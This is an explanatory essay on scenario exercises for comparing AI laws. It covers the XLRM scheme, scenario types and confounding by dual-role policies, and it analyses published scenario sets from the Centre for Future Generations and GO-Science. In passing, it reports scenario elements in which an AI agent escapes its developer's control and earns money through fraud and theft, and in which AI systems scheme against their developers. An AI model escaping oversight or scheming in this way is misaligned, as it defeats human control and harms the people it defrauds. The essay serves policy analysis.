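# Designing AI governance scenario exercises when regulation and AI capability move at different speeds

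## What is a scenario exercise for AI governance, and what goes into one?

A scenario exercise is a way to compare plans when the future is uncertain. Its organisers describe several possible futures and examine how the same plans would fare in each. Military analysts in the United States and state planners in France developed the technique after the Second World War. Oil companies and environmental agencies later adopted it, and governments and research institutes now apply it to the regulation of artificial intelligence.

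A ministry might have parliamentary time for only one AI law and two drafts to choose between. One would require developers to get a licence before releasing a powerful model. The other would let them release models without a licence but make them pay for any harm the models cause. To compare the drafts, officials have to say what AI will look like when each law takes effect, which is difficult.

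Some of the futures they are given may already include a licensing law, because the writers considered licensing part of what makes a future safe. In such a future, the licensing draft adds nothing, and the liability draft benefits from licences it did not create. Timing is also a difficulty. A licensing office needs a statute, staff and tests, and liability needs cases to reach a court. This can take years, while the models change within months. An exercise that tests both laws against AI as it stands on the day of the vote therefore compares them under conditions that will have changed by the time either law is working.

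In such an exercise, the ministry is the decision-maker, the body whose choices the exercise should inform. Its two drafts are policy options, the possible actions whose results the exercise compares. A driver is a factor that shapes how the future unfolds but that the decision-maker does not choose, such as the price of computing power or the law of a neighbouring state. An outcome measure is the quantity or judgement used to rank the options, such as the number of people harmed or the cost to firms. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which people use to think or to test plans, not to predict.

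Not everyone uses "scenario" that way. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, argued that nobody could survey the field without a shared terminology. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and tried to build a composite from their common parts. Early authors used "scenario" only for a course of events and had a separate name for a picture of the end state, while many later ones use it for both. For AI law, the ministry needs the course of events, because a picture of AI in 2035 can leave out whether the law came before or after the harm.

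### The four boxes of XLRM

The best-known scheme for sorting the ingredients comes from RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call it XLRM, after the initials of its four categories. They wanted to fix a weakness in scenario planning, which, according to Bergin's (2004) review of the book, gave them no systematic way to compare policies. Their worked example was the conflict between economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. The ministry's entries below are illustrative.

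| Box | What goes in | RAND's sustainability study | The ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, external uncertainties | Factors outside the decision-maker's control that could decide whether an option works | Economic growth, population, resilience of the environment, values and abilities of later decision-makers | Pace of AI capability, number of capable developers, laws of other states, speed of the courts |
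| L, policy levers | Near-term actions, alone or combined | A tax to cut pollution per unit of output; later, emission milestones | Licensing, liability, both, neither |
| R, relationships | How the uncertainties and levers together produce results | The equations of a computer simulation named Wonderland | How a licence check changes what developers release; how the threat of damages changes their precautions |
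| M, measures | The standards for ranking results | Output per head, longevity and environmental quality, weighted in four ways | People harmed, cost to firms, share of victims who get compensation |

Lempert and colleagues at RAND put the cost, effectiveness and time lags of policy under X. The ministry chooses a law but not how long the law takes to work. Lead time, the time from the decision to pursue a policy to its first practical effect, is therefore one of the drivers, and a careful exercise would try several values for it.

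The choices of later decision-makers also belong under X, the external uncertainties. A licensing law is a lever if this ministry passes it, but an external uncertainty if the government after the next election or the country next door does. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has reviewed scenario methods for AI, also notes that what one actor has to take as fixed may be a lever for another. Designers therefore have to name the decision-maker before they can sort factors into categories. Lempert and colleagues deliberately named no decision-maker for their demonstration. They also said that it could not support real policy conclusions, mainly because it tried so few levers.

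The measures need as much care as the futures. RAND's box M includes a discount rate, which sets how much the near term counts relative to the far term, and the year from which someone looks back to judge the results. Suppose the licensing office costs money from its first day, while liability changes behaviour only after developers have seen a few cases lost. The two drafts could then rank in one order over three years and the opposite order over fifteen, even if nothing about AI changed.

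Writers also use "scenario" in two senses. For Lempert and colleagues, a "future state of the world" is a particular choice of X and R, and a "scenario" is one such state plus one strategy. A ministry with two drafts and ten future states would therefore have twenty scenarios. By the definition given earlier, and in Convergence Analysis's usage, it would have ten, because the drafts are not part of the scenarios. A reader told that licensing "fails in six scenarios" should check which definition the writer is using.

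### Whether the user's own measures belong in the scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a given target. Each category has two types, which *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) describes in detail.

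There are two predictive types. A forecast follows the most likely development and suits the short term. A what-if scenario is a group of forecasts that diverge at a specified event, which for the ministry might be the theft of a leading model. The normative types differ in how much present arrangements must change to reach a target. A preserving scenario reaches the target by adjusting those arrangements, while a transforming scenario is built on the premise that they block it.

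For comparing laws, the most important distinction is between two types of explorative scenario, external and strategic. External scenarios contain only factors beyond the user's control, so they leave out policies and provide conditions in which to develop and assess them. The ministry might write one scenario with fast progress and two dominant developers and another with slow progress and fifty developers, then assess its two draft laws in both. Strategic scenarios include the user's own measures and describe their possible consequences, such as what could happen under fast and slow progress if the ministry licenses developers from next year.

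Strategic and external scenarios are both legitimate. Treating a strategic scenario as an external one causes problems, and the mistake is easy to make because finished narratives are seldom labeled as one or the other. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most scenarios in practice to be hybrids of the two.

Even scenarios meant as neutral background usually have some policy in them. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019), a guide from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, describes a widely used set of national scenarios whose figures assume that current policy continues. The developers chose that assumption so that users could compare new policy with current policy. Many people drafting policy documents and investment plans copied the figures without noticing the assumption.

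The division is much older than the typology. *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) traces it to two institutions of the early Cold War. RAND, founded in 1946 to work exclusively for the US Air Force, studied American strategy in light of things America did not control: Soviet intentions, the arms race, and a new geopolitics. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry, wrote about how a nuclear crisis might escalate and what could halt it.

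In France, Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives in 1957, and the tradition that grew from it became known as *La Prospective*. It studied France for the French government, so the government could influence much of what was studied. Bertrand de Jouvenel, one of its leading figures, looked for "points of fulcrum on which we can exert pressure". Pierre Massé used the approach in the national plan of the early 1960s. Guivarch similarly describes Kahn and Berger as working in parallel, and calls Berger's scenarios normative.

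Hughes explains the contrast by how much power the user has over the system. When Shell wrote its 1972 scenarios, it had little influence over the oil market, so it looked at probable outcomes and learned how to protect itself. The French planners had a lot of influence and looked at preferable outcomes, though they knew they would need other people's consent. A ministry in a mid-sized country is in both positions. It has roughly as little influence over AI capability, which mostly foreign firms produce, as Shell had over the oil market, but it has a lot of influence over its country's laws, subject to other people's consent, as the French planners did. It therefore has reason to use external scenarios for AI capability and strategic scenarios for regulation, and to label which is which.

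According to Hughes, Shell's planners could be so confident because they took the motives of the main actors as known and fixed. AI developers, however, may change their plans when a law changes, and the ministry's choice would then affect factors it had treated as external. Hughes recommends including the user as one of the actors in the scenario. That is more realistic, but it gives up the advantage of external scenarios, which is a background that doesn't depend on the user's choices.

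### The forms an exercise can take

The simplest form is a written set of scenarios in which a few drivers take different values. Korinek, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, varied only the time until artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). His three scenarios were business as usual, arrival in about 20 years, and arrival in about five. Two drivers with two values each give the usual grid of four scenarios.

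The number of scenarios becomes unmanageable as more drivers are added. Kilian and colleagues, in the same review, listed 14 drivers that combine into more than 15 million scenarios, then used expert forecasts and a computational method to reduce these to four. Governments also use written sets of scenarios. The UK government has published one for AI. According to AI Governance Tracker's *AI National Security Scenarios Workshop*, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day-long workshop whose summary covers five possible AI futures. A written set gives officials a common list of futures to plan for, but it does not rank the officials' options.

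A stress test takes one policy option through several scenarios to see where it fails. Shell's rule, as Dammers and colleagues describe it, was to test every significant investment proposal this way before deciding on it. Hua and Belfield did something similar for AI by asking how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as conditions such as the speed of AI development and the number of developers varied. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, so they considered the variables one at a time.

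Convergence Analysis points out that this shortcut hides effects that appear only in combination. Licensing might work under fast progress or with many small developers, but fail when the two occur together. A stress test can identify the conditions under which an option fails, but only if the scenarios include unwelcome conditions. Dammers and colleagues describe a Dutch regional strategy that used only two scenarios, both with high growth. When the 2008 crisis came, it was unclear which of the planned projects would still be worth building.

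In backcasting, planners define a desirable future and then work out how to get there from the present. John Robinson developed the method for energy policy in the 1980s. The ministry might specify that by 2035 every powerful model passes an independent test before release, and then ask when the statute, the testers and the test standards would need to be in place. Backcasting can produce a dated list of steps, and can show that one of them should already have begun. It is a poor way to test how a law would work in an undesirable future.

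In a tabletop exercise, people play roles in a facilitated session and respond to an unfolding scenario, usually under time pressure. RAND ran role-plays and war games in its early years, and Hughes records an old doubt that players may badly misjudge the motives of the foreign actors they represent. Tabletop exercises about AI are mostly crisis drills. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour session with Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the session helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an incident.

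*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In other games, such as Intelligence Rising, players act for states and AI companies racing to build AI.

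Tabletop exercises give participants practice and show where coordination breaks down. Whether they can also compare laws depends on what the organisers vary. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, with the same scenario but different participants advising the US President. That design can show how much the advice depends on who takes part. To compare licensing with liability, an organiser would have to vary the law and keep everything else as steady as possible.

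*Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), the description of an ITU conference session, goes further and argues that tabletop exercises rehearse operational decisions, but that no equivalent method exists for governance frameworks themselves. The first claim describes the crisis drills fairly, but the second is too strong because Hua and Belfield did test a legal regime, though only on paper.

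Computer models are the most demanding form of scenario exercise. In the RAND approach, a program combines strategies with future states to produce hundreds or even millions of cases, then searches for futures in which a promising strategy fails. People study the failures, propose a better strategy and run the search again. This method compares far more cases than any workshop could, though Lempert and colleagues concede that it cannot prove one strategy is better than another in every possible future.

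For AI, Clarke and colleagues instead mapped 26 linked factors and treated a strategy as a change to one of them. Convergence Analysis likes how direct this method is but calls it fragile, because so much has to be right before it produces any results.

The ministry would find R the hardest box to fill in. RAND's team could draw on considerable data and existing models of growth and pollution, but the ministry's officials would have to write an equation for how many dangerous releases a licensing office prevents, with very little experience of licensing AI developers to fit it to.

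## What goes wrong when a policy is both a driver of the scenario and an option under test?

A dual-role policy appears in the same exercise as both a driver and a policy option. The ministry's licensing law becomes one when the scenario writers include licences in some of their futures and the officials then test the draft law in those same futures. In RAND's XLRM scheme, the law is then both an external uncertainty and a policy lever.

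When a policy is both a driver of the scenario and an option under test, the results can be wrong because of circularity, double counting or confounding. These faults can be hard to notice, because the officials still get a result for each draft in each future, and the results may look reasonable. The faults are also easy to mistake for one another, but each needs a different fix.

### Circularity, double counting and confounding

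The test is circular when the scenario's writers have already assumed that the policy succeeded. Suppose they describe a future in which accidents are rare because licensed developers test their models properly. The officials test the licensing draft against this future and find few accidents. They learn nothing about licensing, because the writers chose the low number in advance. Someone who suspected that licence checks would miss the dangerous models would have got the same answer.

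This mistake is easy to make with backcasting. Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe its use in an AI foresight exercise at the Brussels think tank CEPS, which called for policies that would lead to desired outcomes within each of several futures. Later readers would be wrong to take the finished story as evidence that the policies work, because a story written to reach an outcome can't show whether that outcome was achievable.

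Double counting occurs when an analyst subtracts a policy's full effect from a baseline that already includes part of it. Suppose harm would be 60 if no developer tested its models, and a testing law would reduce it to 45. The scenario writers expect most large developers to test voluntarily, so they set baseline harm at 50. An analyst who subtracts the full 15 from this baseline gets 35. The correct figure is still 45, because voluntary testing already accounts for 10 of the 15 points and the law adds only 5. The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and report 5 as the effect of all testing. The ministry may then decide that testing hardly matters and stop encouraging developers to test voluntarily.

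If a policy appears only, or mostly, in futures that also differ from the rest in other ways, its effect is confounded with those differences. For example, the scenario writers might include licensing in the futures with two cautious developers and leave it out of the futures with fifty reckless ones. Comparing these futures would show the combined effect of the licences and the developers, but not how much is due to each.

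An attentive reader can catch circularity in a single scenario, and a list of the policies in each baseline will catch most double counting. Confounding is harder to notice because each scenario can be coherent and fairly written, and the problem shows up only when someone compares the whole set.

### Observing a treaty and imposing one

An invented example shows how large the error from confounding can be. An exercise has ten worlds, and five of them have a major AI incident. Governments sign a treaty after four of the five incidents, because the incidents frighten them. They also sign one in one of the five worlds without an incident.

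| | Worlds with a treaty | Harm in each | Worlds without a treaty | Harm in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major incident | 4 | 40 | 1 | 60 |
| Calm | 1 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Average harm | | 34 | | 36 |

The treaty reduces harm by 20 both after an incident and in calm worlds. But the treaty worlds average (4 × 40 + 10) / 5 = 34, and the others average (60 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 36, so an official who saw only the averages would think the treaty reduces harm by 2 and is hardly worth negotiating.

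The missing 18 points come from the incidents. An incident adds 30 to harm, with or without a treaty. Incidents occur in 80% of the treaty worlds but only 20% of the others, so they add an average of 24 points of harm to the treaty worlds and 6 to the others. The treaty's benefit barely makes up for this 18-point difference.

Statisticians write the two comparisons differently. P(Y | treaty) is the distribution of the outcome Y, here harm, in worlds where we observe a treaty. P(Y | do(treaty)) is its distribution when we impose a treaty on every world. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) explains the difference as one between simply observing a factor and forcing it to a given value through an outside intervention.

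Imposing a treaty means changing the treaty and nothing that came before it. *Causality, mediation and time* describes this as surgery on a diagram of causes, in which the analyst removes the arrow pointing to the treated factor and leaves the rest alone. In the example, that arrow runs from the incident to the treaty, because incidents make governments sign. Once it is removed, incidents still cause harm but no longer determine which worlds get a treaty. If all ten worlds have a treaty, harm is 40 in five worlds and 10 in the other five, an average of 25. If none has a treaty, harm averages 45. The difference of 20 is the treaty's actual effect.

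The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule, the adjustment formula. With T for the policy and Z for the confounder, it reads:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(Y | T = t, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over every value z.

The analyst finds the harm within each kind of world, then weights it by how common that kind is among all the worlds. Half of the ten worlds have an incident, so harm with the treaty is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. The misleading average of 34 came from weighting by the proportions among the treaty worlds, 0.8 and 0.2.

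*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) lists three conditions for a confounder: it causes the outcome, it is associated with the treatment, and it is not a consequence of the treatment. The incident meets all three if it came before the treaty. But a treaty might also prevent later incidents, and an analyst who held those constant would remove part of the benefit she was trying to measure. The record for each world therefore has to include whether the incident happened before or after the governments signed.

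Adjustment also needs some overlap between the groups. Suppose the writers had put a treaty in all five incident worlds and in none of the calm ones. Average harm would be 40 with the treaty and 30 without it, so the treaty would appear to increase harm by 10. The formula could not correct this until someone wrote a calm world with a treaty, because it needs the harm in such a world.

*Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* points out that predicting the effect of an intervention requires either an experiment or an explicit causal model. Unlike ecologists, who cannot rerun a caribou herd's past, a scenario writer can remove the confounding by writing the same world twice, once with the treaty and once without. This provides no evidence that treaties work, because the harm in both versions still comes from the writer's judgement, just as the 20 in this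 example is invented.

The pattern across the ten worlds is also a judgement, since the writers assumed rather than observed that governments sign treaties after roughly four incidents out of five. They may well be right, because disasters often push governments to act. But the more closely the scenarios follow this belief, the more often treaties and incidents occur together, and the less readers can learn about treaties from the averages. Making a set of scenarios more realistic can therefore make it less useful for comparing policies.

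### How the Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios

A published set of AI scenarios shows how such beliefs get into a scenario. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works with European policymakers. AI progress stalls in Plateau, a few companies dominate in Big AI, countries cooperate in Diplomacy, the United States and China compete for supremacy in Arms Race, and AI automates its own development in Takeoff. Each scenario has two endings.

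The Centre for Future Generations also published its method, in enough detail to follow step by step. Its team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. They cut these to nine, looking for parameters that were as causally independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
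- Are guardrails good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that reliably keeps very capable AI aligned with its developer's goals?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any single developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large model publicly available?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to outpace each other?
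- Is there a multilateral AI safety agreement?

The agreement's definition requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to establish a binding framework. The framework must restrict the development of models above some threshold, either everywhere or everywhere outside designated international companies.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. At this stage the agreement is not confounded with any of the other eight parameters. It is present in 256 combinations and absent in 256, and each combination with it can be paired with one that differs only in lacking it. Estimating the harm in both members of each pair would provide the comparison that the ten-world example lacked.

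But nobody can write or read 512 scenarios, so the team worked through pairs and triplets of parameters and discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Their beliefs about policy influenced these judgements. For example, they discarded worlds with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no agreement, reasoning that the first two conditions could not both hold unless an agreement coordinated development. This rule removes 64 combinations and keeps the 64 that differ only in having an agreement. (The Centre defines the narrow lead as less than a year in its list of parameters, but as at least a year in its explanation of this rule.) The rule may be correct, but it is a claim about what an agreement does, made before anyone had tested one.

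The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removed another 128 of the original combinations. They thought governments would not treat AI as a national security priority unless AI was accelerating its own development. So every remaining world with an arms race also has fast-improving AI, and a user who compared these worlds with the others could not separate the effects of the government projects from the effects of the technology.

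Selecting scenarios for relevance had a similar effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Centre for Future Generations left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. Its team didn't think this combination was unlikely, but they thought the misuse cases mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That choice is reasonable for people preparing for misuse, but it would bias a test of a ban on open weights. Every remaining scenario with powerful open-weight models includes large-scale misuse, so the ban would look good in all of them.

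The team then grouped what was left into about ten narratives. They defined the typical US-China rivalry as one with automated AI research, a slight American lead and no international AI treaty, so the lack of a treaty became part of the definition of an arms race. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and their views on how governments behave changed the narratives again. The team had first assumed that the race would lead to acute conflict, but they added a more restrained ending after reviewers argued that states might avoid it.

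Some of the discarded parameters would have been useful for adjustment. The team classed a strong public backlash against AI as "upstream", meaning that it acts mainly through other parameters, because it makes both an agreement and a halt to scaling more likely. An analyst would need to adjust for a factor like this, which affects both the policy and the pace of AI. Public anger still appears in the finished stories as one of the assumptions behind Diplomacy, but neither it nor a major AI incident is among the nine questions.

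### Why comparing Diplomacy with Arms Race does not isolate the agreement

In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, governments cooperate in the Diplomacy scenario but not in Arms Race. The two scenarios also differ in many other ways, both in their stories and in the assumptions behind their compute estimates, so an official couldn't tell what international agreement is worth just by comparing them.

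| | Diplomacy | Arms Race |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point | An AI agent escapes its developer's control in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly by fraud and theft | China steals American model weights in 2027, and US officials keep it quiet |
| Government projects | Jointly funded safety research from 2028 | A secret American project from 2026 and a Chinese state-led consortium |
| Verification | A working group develops it, but it is not ready by early 2029 | No reliable method exists |
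| Growth in the largest training run | 3.25 times a year at first, with a yearly slowdown factor of 0.85 and a further slowdown after the incident | 3.25 times a year at first, with a yearly slowdown factor of 0.875 and a further slowdown if war breaks out |
| Agreement | US–China limits on releasing models in 2029, and a broad treaty in one ending | China proposes a pause in 2028 and the United States refuses |

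The incident is the most obvious confounder. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act. The writers built this belief into Diplomacy, where one of the starting assumptions is that a crisis sparks cooperation. They did something similar in one ending of Plateau, where the United States, the EU and China restrict the publication of model weights only after a wave of automated hacking. When Diplomacy is compared with Arms Race, the agreement and the incident always occur together, as in the version of the ten-world example that no formula could correct.

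The compute figures have the same problem. The Centre for Future Generations attributes the slowdown in Diplomacy to the incident, so an official who credited the agreement with the smaller training runs would be mistaking the incident's effect for the agreement's. The slowdown factors also differ between the scenarios before any such event. If compute grows at the full rate in the first year and the factor then applies once a year, this difference alone gives Arms Race about a third more compute after five years. The Centre chose the factors to fit each narrative and explained them by limits on electricity, chips and data. It estimated training compute and the automation of AI research, neither of which measures harm, so the official would have to supply a figure for harm.

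The two endings of Diplomacy are a closer comparison, because they share a history up to early 2029, including the incident. However, they differ in whether alignment succeeds before they differ in whether a treaty exists. Only Licensed utopia has a treaty that meets the Centre's definition, and governments sign it after researchers find a robust way, in 2030, to stop AI systems from scheming against their developers. Unstable pause has just the deal between the United States and China. In that ending, researchers lose the ability to read the models' reasoning, and work on alignment falls behind.

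Licensed utopia also shows how easily a reader could reason in a circle. The Centre for Future Generations introduces it by asking what would happen if "a global licensing regime made AI safe, stable, and widely beneficial". Safety is part of the question, so it cannot count as a result. In the story, most of the technical safety work is complete before the licensing regime begins.

Repairing the comparison by imposing an agreement on Arms Race and leaving everything else unchanged is harder than in the ten-world example. In Arms Race, the American government refuses the pause because nobody can verify it. An imposed agreement without verification might change little, since each side would suspect the other of cheating. An agreement with working verification might change a lot, but it would also remove one of the assumptions that define the scenario. The official would have to say which of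 these two policies she meant.

Scenario writers might object that such forced combinations produce stories nobody believes, and that a scenario has to make sense before people can think with it. They have a point, because an arms race in which both sides obey a treaty may no longer be an arms race. That makes the Arms Race scenario a poor place to test a treaty, but it doesn't show that treaties fail in arms races.

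The Centre for Future Generations did not set out to estimate the effects of policies, so none of this means it made a mistake in writing the scenarios. It describes them as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for policy planning. Its team considered but decided against giving them likelihoods, so the adjustment formula would have no weights to work with. The team recommends comparing trends across the scenarios instead of relying on single numbers, but a reader can only learn from such a comparison how the futures differ. For planning, the link between incident and agreement is useful. A diplomat who reads Diplomacy learns that a chance to negotiate could open suddenly, and that it would help to have a draft ready.

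The risk is greater when the same scenarios are also used to test policies. In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members judged policy options for Europe against all five futures. The Centre's grant report, Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, dates the work to April 2026 and says the team tested more than forty options and published the twenty that performed well in every scenario. One of the twenty is a "CERN for AI", an international research institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, which the team rated critical in the Diplomacy scenario.

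But Diplomacy already contains a European research institution known as "CERN for AI", which from 2028 coordinates safety research and allocates computing power to it. If the raters pictured Diplomacy without this institution, they were judging the difference it would make, which is a fair test. If they pictured the scenario as written, they may have credited the proposal with benefits already in the baseline. It is unclear from the Centre's account of the scoring which they did. Any such error may not have changed the list, because the raters also considered the institution critical in Arms Race. An instruction to remove each option from the scenario before rating it would have prevented the ambiguity.

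### The test of control

Many of these problems begin when designers sort policies without asking whose decision they are trying to inform. Foresight4Food, an initiative that applies foresight to food systems, separates developments that the decision-makers can influence from those they cannot. By that distinction, a policy is an option if the decision-maker can choose it and a driver if not.

The EU AI Act, for example, is an option for the EU's legislators, who can amend or repeal it, but a driver for a British ministry, which has to plan around it. The ministry could use some scenarios in which the EU enforces the Act strictly and others in which it doesn't. If the ministry listed the Act among its own options, it would be testing a choice it has no power to make. EU legislators who treated the Act as a fixed part of the background would overlook the option of changing it.

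Two decision-makers therefore can't always share a set of scenarios without changing it. In *Useful global-change scenarios*, Parson (2008) observed that many users of climate scenarios need the same elements, such as emissions projections, but in different ways and with different assumptions. He argued that because developers can't involve all these users, they have to be extremely transparent about what the scenarios are based on. The same difficulty arises within a single government. Officials across the British government use GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* to stress-test policies, and a policy that one department is deciding may be a fixed assumption for another. One response is a policy-free baseline, a scenario that leaves out the decision-maker's new policies.

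The test works less well when the decision-maker has some influence but not control. A British ministry cannot amend the AI Act, but it can lobby Brussels or offer to recognise European safety tests. An EU member state can vote on amendments but may be outvoted. Treaties are the clearest case. The agreement in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. Any of those three could block the agreement by staying out but could not bring it about alone.

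In the ten-world example, imposing the treaty reduced harm by 20, which is the right figure for someone who can impose a treaty. Suppose the ministry can only sponsor negotiations, which makes a treaty 15 percentage points more likely in every world. The expected benefit of sponsoring them is then 0.15 × 20 = 3, before subtracting the cost of the negotiations. A ministry that used 20 instead of 3 might give up a domestic law worth 10 to pursue a treaty it could not impose.

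It helps to split such a policy into an option and a set of drivers. The ministry's own move, sponsoring negotiations, is the option, and the other governments' responses are drivers that vary across scenarios. This works as long as the responses don't depend much on the move. If British sponsorship made China more or less willing to sign, the designers would have to say how large the effect is, and nobody has good data on that.

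The Centre for Future Generations faced this problem with its proposal that Europe build technology to verify AI agreements. Raters considered it essential in the Arms Race scenario, but the Centre warned that its success depends on American and Chinese support. If Europe succeeded, one of the scenario's assumptions would no longer hold, and the race might not continue as written. If the two powers refused, the technology would achieve little in that scenario. The proposal's value therefore depends on how far Europe can persuade them. Designers have to estimate this whether they label verification an option or a driver, and they should try more than one value.

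## Can policy be left out of the scenarios and added back separately?

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios, one made in 2023 and published in April 2025, and another published in June 2026. It left UK intervention out of both so that departments could add their own policies and see what difference they made. This removes most but not all dual-role policies. It also leaves each department to work out how to put a policy back in, a problem climate researchers have worked on for more than a decade.

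### How GO-Science left UK policy out

The earlier set comes from GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). GO-Science grouped 27 uncertainties about AI under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It gave each heading two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

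For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept the method but used six uncertainties. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's. A high security score means systems mostly behave as intended and misuse does less damage.

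| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

UK policy has no column of its own, and the two reports describe its absence differently. In the earlier report, GO-Science calls the scenarios "policy off" and says it avoided imagining new regulations. In the later one, it writes that the scenarios "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government". Read literally, this would exclude existing British laws, such as data protection rules.

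The stories don't follow that literal reading. In Slow Burn, worries about legal liability hold back the use of AI. In Take-Off, some jobs survive because regulation prohibits automating them. GO-Science doesn't say whose laws these are, but its scenarios focus on Britain, so some of the laws are presumably British. Both sets of scenarios seem to keep existing law and leave out new law. Neither lists the laws it keeps, so an official who wanted to test repealing a rule couldn't be sure the scenarios included it.

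Other governments' policies stay in the scenarios. In Take-Off, the US government has brought the leading American companies into a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector. A British department controls neither policy, so both are drivers for it.

### UK policies that stayed in

Global cooperation is harder to keep separate from British policy. At the top of that scale, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI. In Augmented Growth, which scores 5, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have set joint safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so British ministers must have agreed to those standards, which means the scenario contains a UK policy.

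Suppose an official uses Augmented Growth to test whether Britain should spend two years negotiating such standards. She would find little benefit because the standards already exist in that scenario, and she might wrongly conclude that the proposal is weak. The earlier set of scenarios has the same problem. Its high-cooperation outcome includes aligned regulation, and GO-Science also recommends stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" step for policymakers. One fix is to rewrite Augmented Growth so that the other countries are ready to agree and Britain has not yet decided.

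Public services raise the same problem. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI has transformed these services, and patients get better diagnoses and treatment. The British state pays for most of the country's healthcare, so somebody in government must have decided to use these systems. A health department that tested that decision in either scenario would find many of the benefits already included.

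GO-Science encourages departments to write versions for their own fields, which gives them a chance to fix this. A health department might hold capability at 3, so that the same AI is available in every scenario, and vary what matters to hospitals. Some of what it varies would be its own choices. For example, the government largely decides whether Britain builds medical AI or buys it from abroad, though this can look like uncertainty about the market. The price and reliability of foreign systems are drivers, while building or buying is an option. If the department put "Britain buys" in one scenario and "Britain builds" in another, it would turn its own decision into a dual-role policy. Holding capability fixed would also prevent the department from learning whether its plan would work if AI progressed faster.

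Including an existing policy in a scenario's background sometimes helps. In Transformation Economy, energy prices and planning constraints stop Britain from building enough data centres, so it relies on European cloud computing and profits go abroad. Because the scenario explicitly includes planning rules, which are UK policy, as a constraint, an official who wants to test planning reform knows what to remove and what should change as a result.

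The exclusion also affects one of GO-Science's headline findings, that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios cannot show how much of that harm a government would prevent, because none is paired with a version in which the UK intervenes. For the earlier set, GO-Science went further and deliberately left out any largely benign future, since most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need policy. That belief shaped the selection, so the five troubled futures are not independent evidence that policy is necessary.

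The 2026 set is more balanced. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to show more of the opportunities, and in Slow Burn, security measures contain most harms without any new British law. "Government" also has a broader meaning in the finding than in the exclusion. Take-Off has the gravest dangers of the five scenarios and the most involvement by the American and Chinese governments. The finding may well be right, but the case for it has to rest on the research and expert advice that GO-Science used alongside the scenarios.

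### Describing only what AI can do

A simpler way to keep policy out is to describe only what AI can do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), does this for four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can, with a lot of help, do tasks that take people hours. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. For each trajectory, the paper scores nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is human level.

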